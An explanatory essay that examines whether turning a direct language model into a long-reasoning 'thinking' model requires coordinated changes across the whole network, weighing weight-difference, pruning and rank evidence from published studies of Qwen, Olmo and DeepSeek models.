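# Does learning to reason before answering require changes across the whole network?

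## Direct and thinking models, and how their weights come to differ

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Some, called direct models, answer a question more or less at once, perhaps with a few lines of working. Others, called thinking models or, by many developers, reasoning models, write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often checking their work and starting again.

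Direct and thinking models often share the same design, down to the size of every part, but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) subtracted one model's weights from the other's for two pairs of models. They argued that the shift from quick answers to long reasoning probably takes coordinated changes across the whole network. Judging that argument requires some idea of where the weights are in the network and how training changes them.

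### Where the weights sit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and a stack of layers then transforms these vectors in turn. Qwen3 is a family of openly released models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, and Qwen3-4B, the version with about four billion weights, has 36 layers.

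Each layer has two main parts, attention and feed-forward. Attention moves information between positions in the text. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each position draws on earlier ones, and its value and output matrices determine what information that position takes from them. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using larger matrices that usually hold most of the layer's weights. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to keep the numbers in a workable range. Their weights are short lists that make up a tiny share of the total. Some models split the feed-forward part into alternatives called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token.

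After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Generating each token therefore takes one pass through the same layers, and everything the model has written so far is input to the next pass.

A thinking model reasons with the same components as a direct model. It runs them for more tokens and stores intermediate results in the text it generates.

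### Two plus three

The contrast is easiest to see on a problem that needs no reasoning. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to add 2 and 3. A direct model answers 5 and stops. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early thinking model, reached 5 within its first 39 tokens but continued to 901. It broke the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, subtracted to check, and redid the addition in binary and in Roman numerals. The researchers counted 13 solutions, using seven distinct strategies.

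Direct models also write out some steps when a problem needs them. On MATH500, a set of high-school competition problems, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 553 tokens per answer from the direct model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, against 2,408 from QwQ-32B-Preview and 2,704 from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, distinguish a short chain of thought, which follows a single line to the answer, from a long one, which goes deeper, branches into alternatives and returns to earlier steps to correct them. Length is the easiest difference to measure, but it is only a rough proxy for the others.

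The extra text can lower accuracy on easy problems. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave 53 models basic tasks such as sorting, multiplying and finding a median. Phi-4, a direct model from Microsoft, averaged 379 tokens and 79% accuracy, while Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens and 72% accuracy.

Thinking is most useful on hard problems. Qwen3-32B can run with thinking on or off, and a short flag in the user's message switches between the two modes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested it on AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics contest, where it scored 21.3% with thinking off and 70.9% with thinking on. Both scores come from the same weights, so one set of weights can support both strategies, and an instruction in the text can select between them. By contrast, Qwen released each of the pairs that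 Lan and colleagues compared as two separate sets of weights, labelled "Instruct" and "Thinking". For the hardest tasks in its own tests, Qwen allowed the smaller of the two thinking models up to 81,920 tokens per answer.

### From one base model to two kinds of model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text well but has had little training as an assistant. Developers make both direct and thinking models by training a base model further, and their methods vary.

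The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example texts. At each position, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token, then computes which way to nudge each weight to raise that probability. Examples with short answers push the model towards answering directly, and examples with long reasoning push it towards thinking first.

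Training a model on examples written by another, usually stronger, model (the teacher) is called distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned existing small Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples that it had curated with its large thinking model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting models outperformed the small models that DeepSeek had tried to train by reinforcement learning. The Qwen team also distilled its smaller models, using about a tenth of the computing time that its full four-stage process required. In part of this training, the small models wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

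Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example solutions. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek's version samples 16 attempts at each question and scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal.

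Most developers apply RLVR to a model that SFT has already taught to write long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was trained this way, with SFT on a few thousand examples, then RLVR, then more SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and then a last round of reinforcement learning. The gains from each stage can be compared in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on more than two million examples, with reasoning text mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with RLVR on verifiable tasks and some general chat. SFT had already produced a thinking model, and the later stages improved it. The version with 32 billion weights scored 66.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT, 70.7% after the training on pairs and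 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.1%.

RLVR can also start directly from the base model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the format kept the reasoning separate from it, and the model was given no worked examples. Over 10,400 training steps, responses grew steadily longer, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point the model began to use the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work. Researchers dispute how much of this was new. Zhang and colleagues cite later analysis that attributes the self-corrections to tendencies from pretraining that reinforcement learning amplified. Base training often includes examples of such reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, deliberately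 put reasoning traces into the late stages of Olmo 3's base training, before any of the steps above.

Direct models go through much of the same training as thinking models, with different data, and can even be trained from a thinking model. Olmo 3 Instruct, the direct model in the Olmo 3 family, also went through SFT, preference pairs and RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues started its training from the fine-tuned thinking checkpoint instead of the base model, because this raised the average score of an intermediate version from 44.5 to 47.8. They found that answers stayed short, with no remnant of the thinking text. At seven billion weights, the thinking checkpoint scored 57.6% on AIME 2025 and the direct model fine-tuned from it scored 7.2%. Training can evidently switch long reasoning off as well as on, and a direct model is not always the starting point for a thinking one.

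### Delta and relative distance

Since the two models have the same shape, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The delta is the list of differences between corresponding weights, usually between a model after a stage of training and the same model before it. For a pair such as Lan and colleagues', it is the thinking model's weights minus the direct model's. *$S^3$* (2026), which aims to make thinking models more efficient, starts from the same subtraction and distinguishes the size of a delta from its effect on what the network computes.

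To get a single number out of billions of differences, Lan and colleagues use the relative distance:

relative distance = length of the delta / length of the starting model's weights

Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. In their pairs, the direct model counts as the starting model.

Take a model with only three weights. The direct version has (2, −1, 2) and the thinking version has (2.1, −1.2, 2.2).

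| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 2 | −1 | 2 | √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 |
| Thinking model | 2.1 | −1.2 | 2.2 | about 3.27 |
| Delta | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 |

The relative distance is 0.3 / 3, or 10%. A delta of (0.3, 0, 0) would also give 10%, though it changes only one weight.

A 10% change in the weights would be large for a real model. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), two ways of fine-tuning a model on mathematics changed its weights by 0.51% and 0.60%.

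When the thinking and direct models were both trained from the same base model, the delta between their weights reflects both models' training. If the thinking model is the base plus a change A, and the direct model is the base plus a change B, the delta is A − B. It therefore includes whatever changes the direct model's training made to tone, formatting or tool use, as well as any changes related to reasoning.

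Three more tools come up repeatedly in work on these differences.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains an addition to some of the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the thinnest pair has 2,000 trainable numbers, but their product can change all one million entries.

Interpolation combines the weights of two models in a weighted average, (1 − λ) × direct + λ × thinking, to produce a new model. In the toy case, λ = 0.5 gives (2.05, −1.1, 2.1). Developers also use such averages in ordinary model production. For example, Ettinger and colleagues made their fine-tuned thinking checkpoint by averaging two runs with different learning rates.

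The bf16 format stores each weight in 16 bits, with only two or three significant decimal digits of precision. The next bf16 value above 2 is about 2.016, so if a training update adds 0.005 to a weight of 2, the result rounds back to 2.

### One question in three forms

If any difference counts as a change, learning to reason at length changed the whole toy model, since all three of its weights moved. Real models can come close to that. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared variants of Qwen3-14B and found that about 98% of the weights had changed, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning, though only about 55% had changed in the normalisation layers. How far the weights move is less settled and depends on the training method. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) measured much larger updates from SFT than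 from reinforcement learning.

Training was free to change all three toy weights and did, but it may not have needed to. Adjusting only the third weight, with the first two held fixed, might have produced a model that reasons just as long and just as well. Comparing finished models cannot rule this out. To find out, researchers have to restrict which weights training can change and see whether long reasoning still appears.

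To test whether the behaviour needs the whole change, researchers can start with the finished thinking model, reset its first weight from 2.1 to 2, and give it a hard problem. If the model still works through the problem at length and gets it right, the behaviour did not depend on that part of the delta, even though training produced that part.

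## The argument that a change of strategy changes the whole network

Lan and colleagues came to their argument because they wanted models that reason a moderate amount, and hoped to make them by averaging the weights of a direct model and a thinking model. Such averages often work when both models come from the same pretrained model. The usual explanation is that fine-tuned relatives tend to lie in one region of low error, so the weights between them also give low error. This is called mode connectivity. But the evidence for it came from models trained on different subjects, or from training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Lan and colleagues suspected that the weights of a direct and a thinking model might be much further apart, with high error in between.

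### From strategy to weights

Lan and colleagues argue that a direct model and a thinking model differ in computational strategy, since one prefers to answer immediately and the other to deliberate, whereas models fine-tuned for different subjects differ in what they know. They regard fine-tuning for a new subject as a local adjustment to what pretraining has built, but write that a change of strategy "likely necessitates global, coordinated adjustments across the model's parameters". Adjustments are coordinated when each has its effect only if the others are present. Adjustments on that scale could move the weights much further than new knowledge would.

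The paper first presents this as a hypothesis, hedged with "likely" and "could". Its claims are less hedged after the weights have been measured. It says that the distances substantiate the hypothesis, and that the density of the changes implies that deep thinking is not a "localized, plug-and-play module". The argument therefore depends mostly on the measurements.

The paper gives no argument for its one-sentence claim that a new strategy involves coordinated change, but a decent one can be made. At every token of a solution, a model can continue its current line, check an earlier step, start again, or stop and answer. Suppose it wrote 7 × 8 = 54 three lines ago. To recover, its attention matrices have to retrieve that product, and its feed-forward matrices have to detect the error. Later layers then have to make a word like "wait" more probable than the next line of working. After that,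 the model has to stop using the old product, although it is still in the text.

Noticing an error, acting on it and deciding when to stop probably depend on different matrices in different layers, and none is much use alone. If the model detects an error but its next word doesn't change, the error remains. If it only becomes more likely to write "wait", it rechecks needlessly, as QwQ-32B-Preview did when it redid 2 + 3 in binary and in Roman numerals. The model also has to judge when to stop, because it will fail hard problems if it stops too early and waste thousands of tokens if it stops too late. On this view, a new strategy is a set of adjustments that have to fit together, and a change in an early layer can force changes in later ones because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

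I find this plausible as a description of what a thinking model must be able to do.

The argument is much weaker as an account of what the direct model lacks. If pretraining has already taught a model to spot a multiplication error and to write "wait" when it does, further training may only need to strengthen the link between the two. A change to one matrix in one layer also acts on every token of a 5,000-token solution, since all tokens pass through the same layers. A new strategy can therefore affect every step of the reasoning without requiring changes across the whole network.

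### What the weights show

Lan and colleagues measured two pairs of Qwen models from July 2025, each pair consisting of a Thinking and an Instruct version. They compared these with two pairs of seven-billion-weight models that Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had merged successfully in *Language Models are Super Mario*.

| Pair | Kind | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | thinking and direct | 7.90% |
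| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | thinking and direct | 3.78% |
| WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B and WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2 | both direct | 0.64% |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus | both direct | 0.55% |

The smaller Qwen pair is 12 to 14 times as far apart as the comparison pairs, and the larger pair is six to seven times as far apart. The Qwen pairs also differ from each other by a factor of two, though both make the same change of strategy. The argument doesn't explain this gap, though larger models may need to change less.

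Lan and colleagues also plotted the difference in each weight and marked the range from −0.002 to +0.002, which they took to contain nearly all the differences in Yu and colleagues' successful merge. That range actually describes how far a fine-tuned model's weights are from those of its own base. Two models that each stay within 0.002 of a shared base can be 0.004 apart, so the range is somewhat too strict for comparing two models fine-tuned from the same base. The differences in the Qwen pairs spread far beyond even 0.004.

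Lan and colleagues found that no small group of weights dominates the change. They plotted the cumulative distribution of the squared differences, and it closely follows the curve for the difference between two independent random numbers from the same Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. In a Gaussian delta, the 10% of weights that changed most account for about 44% of the squared length. If training had altered only a small module, most differences would be near zero and a few would be large.

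This is good evidence that the delta is dense, but not that the changes are coordinated, because independent random noise would give the same curve. The curve also doesn't depend on which weight each difference belongs to, so shuffling the differences at random among the weights would leave it unchanged, even though this would almost certainly break the model.

### Dropping half of the delta

The pruning test bears more directly on whether the changes depend on one another. Yu and colleagues had introduced drop-and-rescale (DARE), which deletes each entry of a delta with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, each entry has an even chance of being deleted, and those that remain are doubled. In the toy model, whose delta was (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), deleting only the second entry gives (0.2, 0, 0.4). Averaged over many random deletions, the output of any one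 matrix stays the same, though a single round of deletions can shift it noticeably.

Yu and colleagues could usually delete 90% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's delta, the difference between its weights and those of the model it was trained from, with little loss of performance. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, still worked after losing 99%. But when Lan and colleagues deleted 99%, 90% or only 50% of the difference between a Thinking model and its Instruct counterpart, the model lost nearly all its language ability. The same happened when they measured the delta from what they call the corresponding pretrained model.

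The 99% figure makes the contrast look sharper than it is, since the versions of WizardMath with 7 and 13 billion weights also failed at that rate. The collapse at 50% is the striking result. Lan and colleagues conclude that a sparse approximation cannot easily replace the delta, and for a randomly chosen half, doubled in size, that is clearly right. (A smaller loss is survivable: their merged models include some made with a drop rate of 20%, and these work.)

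The collapse's connection to reasoning is less clear. The pruned models could hardly use language at all, whereas a Thinking model that had lost only parts of its strategy might be expected to answer more briefly or check its work less often. Deleting the whole delta gives back the other model, and both models write fluent text. The changes may depend on one another, as the argument requires, or doubling large differences at random may do so much damage that it hides any other effect.

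Yu and colleagues found a milder case of the same ambiguity in a chat model, WizardLM-70B. Its score on an instruction-following test fell sharply when they dropped 90% of its delta, and they suggested that its changes depended more heavily on one another. If they are right, such dependence is not limited to long reasoning.

### Close relatives as a yardstick

How remarkable 7.90% is depends on which models were compared to get 0.55% and 0.64%. The models' histories suggest that those in each pair are closely related, whereas Lan and colleagues treat the pairs as typical of models that specialise in different domains of knowledge.

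Turdus was trained very lightly, with one pass of preference training on about 1,200 modified Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to (Hromada, 2024). It started from a general chat model, NeuralMarcoro14-7B. Its partner, NeuralBeagle14-7B, is a preference-trained version of a merge called Beagle14-7B, and one of the models in that merge descends from Marcoro14-7B-slerp (mlabonne, 2024). The names suggest that Turdus and its partner share an ancestor. Yu and colleagues list both as descendants of Beagle14-7B, which would make them even more closely related. Either way, both are general chat models rather than specialists in any domain of knowledge, and both came from the same hobbyist community, where developers merged and retrained each other's models to climb a public leaderboard.

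About the other pair, Yu and colleagues report only that both models derive from Mistral-7B. (It was this pair whose merge reached first place on the leaderboard, not the pair with Turdus, as Lan and colleagues have it.)

So the low figures show how little two related models differ after light retraining. A better comparison would be between two direct models that one developer had trained heavily from the same base on different data. If they also differed by several percent, the difference between the Thinking and Instruct models would need no special explanation. Lan and colleagues report no such pair.

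A case in Yu and colleagues' paper gives this argument some support. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, well within the range where drop-and-rescale works, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of the delta from Llama 2, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 63.4% to zero.

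This model differs greatly from its base and collapses under even gentler pruning, but the difference comes mostly from a great deal of extra training on code. It had not been taught to think at length before answering. Yu and colleagues did not compute a relative distance for it, so it is not in the table above. It is still the strongest evidence against reading the Qwen measurements as the mark of a new strategy, because it shows that heavy training in a subject can produce the same signs.

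### What else separates the Qwen models

The argument also needs the Thinking and Instruct models to differ in strategy and in little else. There is very little public information about whether they do. Qwen summarizes the training of both larger models, direct and thinking, as "Pretraining & Post-training", and its descriptions of the smaller pair are just as brief. The descriptions omit what data went into each model, how long the training took, and whether the two versions started from the base model or a later checkpoint. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* dates from May 2025, two months before these versions came out. Lan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Qwen did not make the thinking model by training the direct one further.

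It is also unclear whether the pruning test used a purely pretrained model for comparison. Lan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the base for the smaller pair in their merging experiments, and Qwen lists that model as post-trained too. If the pruning test used the same base, its delta did not start from a purely pretrained model either.

What Qwen does advertise suggests that the direct models changed in many ways at once. For both Instruct models it claims substantial gains in long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that seldom come up in text. The highlights for the smaller Thinking model mention reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences, but not long-tail knowledge. The larger Instruct model also improved greatly on the non-thinking mode of its predecessor:

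| Test | Older non-thinking mode | Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 42.2 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 33.2 | 90.0 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 72.2 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 21.6 | 61.3 |

These are gains over an older model, so they do not prove that the Thinking and Instruct versions differ in knowledge. Any knowledge training both versions shared would largely cancel out of the delta. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 7.90% comes from training unrelated to reasoning.

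### How direct is a direct model?

The AIME score in the last row raises a different problem, because the model presumably reached 61% by writing out long solutions, even though it has no separate thinking block. It would be very surprising if a model of this size could solve that many AIME problems by answering at once. For mathematics, Qwen recommends adding "Please reason step by step" to the prompt, and for most questions it suggests allowing 16,384 tokens of output.

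Many direct models reason before answering even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 openly released models for only the final answer, with any thinking mode switched off. On two mathematics tests, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens. Length is a loose sign of reasoning, so they had another model read a sample. It found a genuine step towards the answer in roughly two thirds of the long mathematics replies and in at most 1% of the short ones. When the prompt ruled out all written working, about one reply in three was still long.

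Ariel and colleagues had to force the model to answer directly, by writing the opening of the answer box into its reply and limiting it to 16 more tokens. In one of their examples, the larger of the direct models that Lan and colleagues compared was asked for only the final answer to a question about dividing 10 by two thirds. It wrote 84 tokens, including its working. When the answer box was already opened, the model used 12 tokens and got the answer wrong.

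Asking a model for only the answer can produce very different results from forcing it to give only the answer. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from 2026, with its thinking mode off. When they asked for only the answer, it still gave long replies to 79% of 398 competition problems. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. The smaller gain understates how much written reasoning helps this model, because the model was already reasoning in most of the replies that were meant to be direct.

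On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of long replies ranged from 0% to 100% across the 29 models. A few lines in the prompt can also affect whether a model works through a problem or answers immediately. When Ariel and colleagues put five example questions, with answers but no working, before the real one, the average share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, with no change to the weights. The examples mostly suppressed brief working rather than thousands of tokens of checking and restarting, so this is a smaller change of strategy than the one Lan and colleagues have in mind.

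Lan and colleagues allow for some of this, since they define direct models as ones that need not show their reasoning. But any reasoning those models do show narrows the change of strategy that the delta has to explain. Scores from the earlier Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can run with its thinking mode on or off using the same weights, give a rough idea of how much. On Ariel and colleagues' competition problems, it scored 32.0% when forced to answer at once, 87.3% when asked to reason step by step with thinking mode off, and 97.3% with thinking mode on.

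## What it can mean for a change to be global

Lan and colleagues measured how far and how densely the weights of two models differ, and took the result as evidence of a global, coordinated adjustment. "Global" can refer to at least five properties of a change:

- the share of weights that it alters
- its spread over layers and types of matrix
- its rank, the number of independent directions in which it acts
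- its degrees of freedom, the number of values that training was free to choose
- coordination, meaning that its parts work only in combination

A change can be global in one of these ways and local in the others.

### Three changes to one matrix

Take a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. It has 1,000,000 entries and turns one vector of 1,000 numbers into another.

The smallest LoRA addition is a rank-one change, the product of one column and one row. In a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, those 2,000 numbers can alter all 1,000,000 entries. But the change only computes one weighted sum of the input's numbers and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output, so the output can shift only along one line, whatever the input.

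If training changes only the diagonal, the 1,000 entries running from the top left corner to the bottom right, it changes 0.1% of the matrix. The change still has full rank, because each number in the input shifts a different number in the output. Its rank is a thousand times that of the rank-one change, even though it has half as many degrees of freedom.

Finally, suppose we fill a second matrix with random numbers, freeze it, and train only the multiple of it that we add to the first. Every entry of the first matrix changes, and the rank of the change is almost certainly 1,000, but the change has only one degree of freedom because training adjusts only that multiple.

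| Change | Entries altered | Rank | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column times one row | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Diagonal only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One number times a fixed random matrix | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Every entry free | 1,000,000 | up to 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Real training also produces changes similar to the other cases. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged but still makes changes of nearly full rank. TinyLoRA, a method from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, multiplies fixed random matrices by a few trained numbers.

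Spread is only meaningful for a whole network. A network with 36 layers and seven weight matrices per layer has 252 matrices. If each matrix has a million entries, changing one entry in every matrix alters one weight in a million but reaches every layer and every type of matrix. Retraining a single layer completely alters 2.8% of the weights, all in that layer.

Counting changed weights can also hide where the changes are large, because a change can touch every layer and still be mostly in the late ones. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT barely changed the early layers of a 13-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, and the changes grew steadily larger after the midpoint.

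### Exact and effective rank

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another. The size of each piece is its singular value, written σ, and the squared sizes add up to the squared length of the whole matrix. The exact rank is the number of pieces with a size above zero, however tiny. An effective rank counts only the pieces that matter for size, for instance those needed to reach 90% of the squared length:

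effective rank = smallest r for which σ₁² + … + σᵣ² ≥ 0.9 × (sum of all σ²)

The exact rank and the effective rank can differ enormously. Adding random noise of length 0.1, spread over all the entries, to a rank-one change of length 1 raises the exact rank from 1 to 1,000. The effective rank stays at 1 because the largest piece still holds about 99% of the squared length. By contrast, a diagonal change with 1,000 equal entries has an exact rank of 1,000 and an effective rank of 900. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that a small disturbance can change the exact rank a great deal but hardly moves the stable rank, another effective measure, which divides the total squared size by that of the largest piece.

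Rounding weights to bf16 can add such noise by itself, so an exact rank near the maximum, like the one Mukherjee and colleagues report, doesn't show whether a few directions dominate.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. On average, the largest piece had 19.3% of the length of the change after reinforcement learning and 12.6% after distillation, or only about 4% and 2% of the squared length. These shares are still large compared with a random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, where the largest piece would hold about 0.4% of the squared length. But even the top 1% of directions together held only about 13% of the squared length after reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues call these updates approximately low-rank, which is hard to reconcile with their figures if rank is judged by size. Ye,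 Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, also found that the effective rank remains substantial.

Both groups are interested in the largest piece because of how it affects reasoning scores after they enlarge it to the length of the full change. That effect is a matter of function, which no measure of rank can determine.

### Edits that work only together

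Coordination is the hardest of the five properties to see in the weights. A simple example is a network of two layers with one weight each, which multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Both weights start at 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1, but the correct output is 1.2.

| First weight | Second weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
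| 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.2 |
| −1.2 | −1 | 1.2 | 0 |

Either edit alone flips the sign of the output and makes the error about ten times worse, but together they remove the error. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains the same pattern in genetics, called reciprocal sign epistasis, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but advantageous together.

Coordination between two edits can be measured as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Here the first edit shifts the output by −2.2, the second by −2, and both together by +0.2. This difference, called the interaction, is 0.2 − (−4.2) = 4.4, whereas independent edits would give zero. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) makes this comparison for edits in different layers of a transformer. For larger sets of layers, *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026)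 isolates the part of a computation that appears only when all the layers in the set act together.

In the two-weight network, the interaction equals the product of the two edits, (−2.2) × (−2), so it shrinks quickly as the edits get smaller. Two edits of 0.01 would each shift the output by 0.01, and their interaction would add only 0.0001. In larger networks too, the combined effect of sufficiently small edits is close to the sum of their separate effects. The large distance between the Qwen models therefore allows more coordination between edits than a small distance would, but it isn't evidence that the edits are coordinated.

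Ordinary training would probably not find the edits in the table. At each step, it calculates a change to each weight as if the others were fixed. It would therefore raise both weights to about 1.095, and each of those edits helps by itself. Strong dependence between edits has to build up over many steps.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests for such dependence in real models. The test puts a trained model's late layers on top of either the base model's early layers or the trained model's own, and compares how much the late layers change the output in each case. In all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, the late layers changed the output more on top of the trained early layers.

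In OpenMath2, a mathematics model, the late layers shifted token scores towards the trained answer by more than three units even when placed on top of the base model's early layers. That is enough to multiply the odds of one token against another about twentyfold. Coordination between early and late layers is evidently a matter of degree, and ordinary instruction training produces some of it, so finding it in a thinking model would not by itself connect it to long reasoning.

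### What changes and what has to change

Claims about each of the five properties can differ in strength. The weakest is that training does change the weights in this way. A stronger claim is that such a change is necessary for full performance, even if a smaller change is enough to start long reasoning. The strongest is that long reasoning can't appear at all without such a change. Lan and colleagues use the phrase "likely necessitates" without specifying which kind of necessity they mean.

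A change can be global in one sense but not in another, as a toy problem in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) shows. The problem divides 1,000 numbers into ten groups of 100. The numbers in the first group have to add up to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Gradient training from a random start alters all 1,000, because every number in a group has the same influence on the sum. But changing one number in each group would be enough. That is 1% of the numbers and ten degrees of freedom, though the change does have to reach every group.

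Measuring a finished model shows what changed, but not whether those changes were necessary. Mukherjee and colleagues infer from the even spread of updates over layers that recovering the trained model's behaviour requires updating every layer. But training might have spread its updates evenly even if updating a few layers would have been enough. Similarly, a finished model can depend on two coordinated edits even if the problem could have been solved without both. Undoing either edit in the finished two-weight network makes it fail, yet changing only the first weight of the original network, to 1.2, would have solved the problem.

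One successful small edit is enough to refute the claim that a larger change is necessary, but only for the properties that the experiment restricted. Morris and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics scores by training only 13 numbers, but those numbers acted on matrices throughout the network. Such a result can show that few degrees of freedom are enough, but not that changing one layer would be. A higher score also doesn't establish that the model learned to reason before answering, because it could come from better formatting or shorter reasoning. The researchers would need to look for long answers in which the model checks its work and restarts.

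Failed searches for a small edit are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues train only a few numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights, and increase how many they train until training succeeds. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied this method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They ran 100 trainings for each model and dataset, trying four learning rates in each, and still thought the true minimum was probably much lower than the one they found. Random directions can miss a solution that better-chosen directions would reach. A failure is stronger evidence that no small edit exists when the search covered many kinds of edit, learning rates and lengths of training, and when full training succeeded under the same conditions.

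Only a proof can rule out every small edit. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) gives two such proofs for simple networks. The first is for a stack of linear layers, whose combined effect is a single matrix. If the difference between that matrix and the target has rank 1,000, the ranks of the changes to the individual layers must add up to at least 1,000. These changes do not have to be spread across the network. With 36 layers, a change of rank 28 in every layer is enough, but so is a change of rank 1,000 in one layer.

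The second proof concerns a network with random weights. If its first layer stays frozen, retraining the later layers cannot make it match even a one-layer target exactly, so the change has to include the first layer. Neither proof transfers directly to thinking models, which start from pretrained weights and have to reason well rather than reproduce a given function exactly.

It is more plausible that a global change is necessary for full performance than that it is necessary for the behaviour to appear at all. Li and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network with 199,210 weights and needed only about 750 free numbers to reach 90% of the performance of ordinary training. Fully matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly as many free numbers as there are weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that 207 free numbers were enough to train RoBERTa-Large, an older language model,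 to the same 90% threshold at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

A threshold set at 90% of the final score can be misleading for reasoning. Suppose a direct model scores 65% on a test and its thinking counterpart scores 70%. Ninety percent of the final score is 63%, which the direct model exceeds without any further training. Requiring 90% of the gain would raise the threshold to 69.5%.

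| Property | What detects it | What would count as local |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights changed | Comparing each stored weight before and after training | Nearly all weights keep their values |
| Spread over layers and matrix types | Adding up the number and squared size of changes in each layer and type of matrix | Nearly all of the change is in a few layers or one type of matrix |
| Rank | Singular value decomposition of the change to each matrix, with both exact and effective rank | One or a few directions hold nearly all of the squared size |
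| Degrees of freedom | Training with fewer and fewer free numbers until the behaviour or the full score is lost | A few hundred free numbers are enough |
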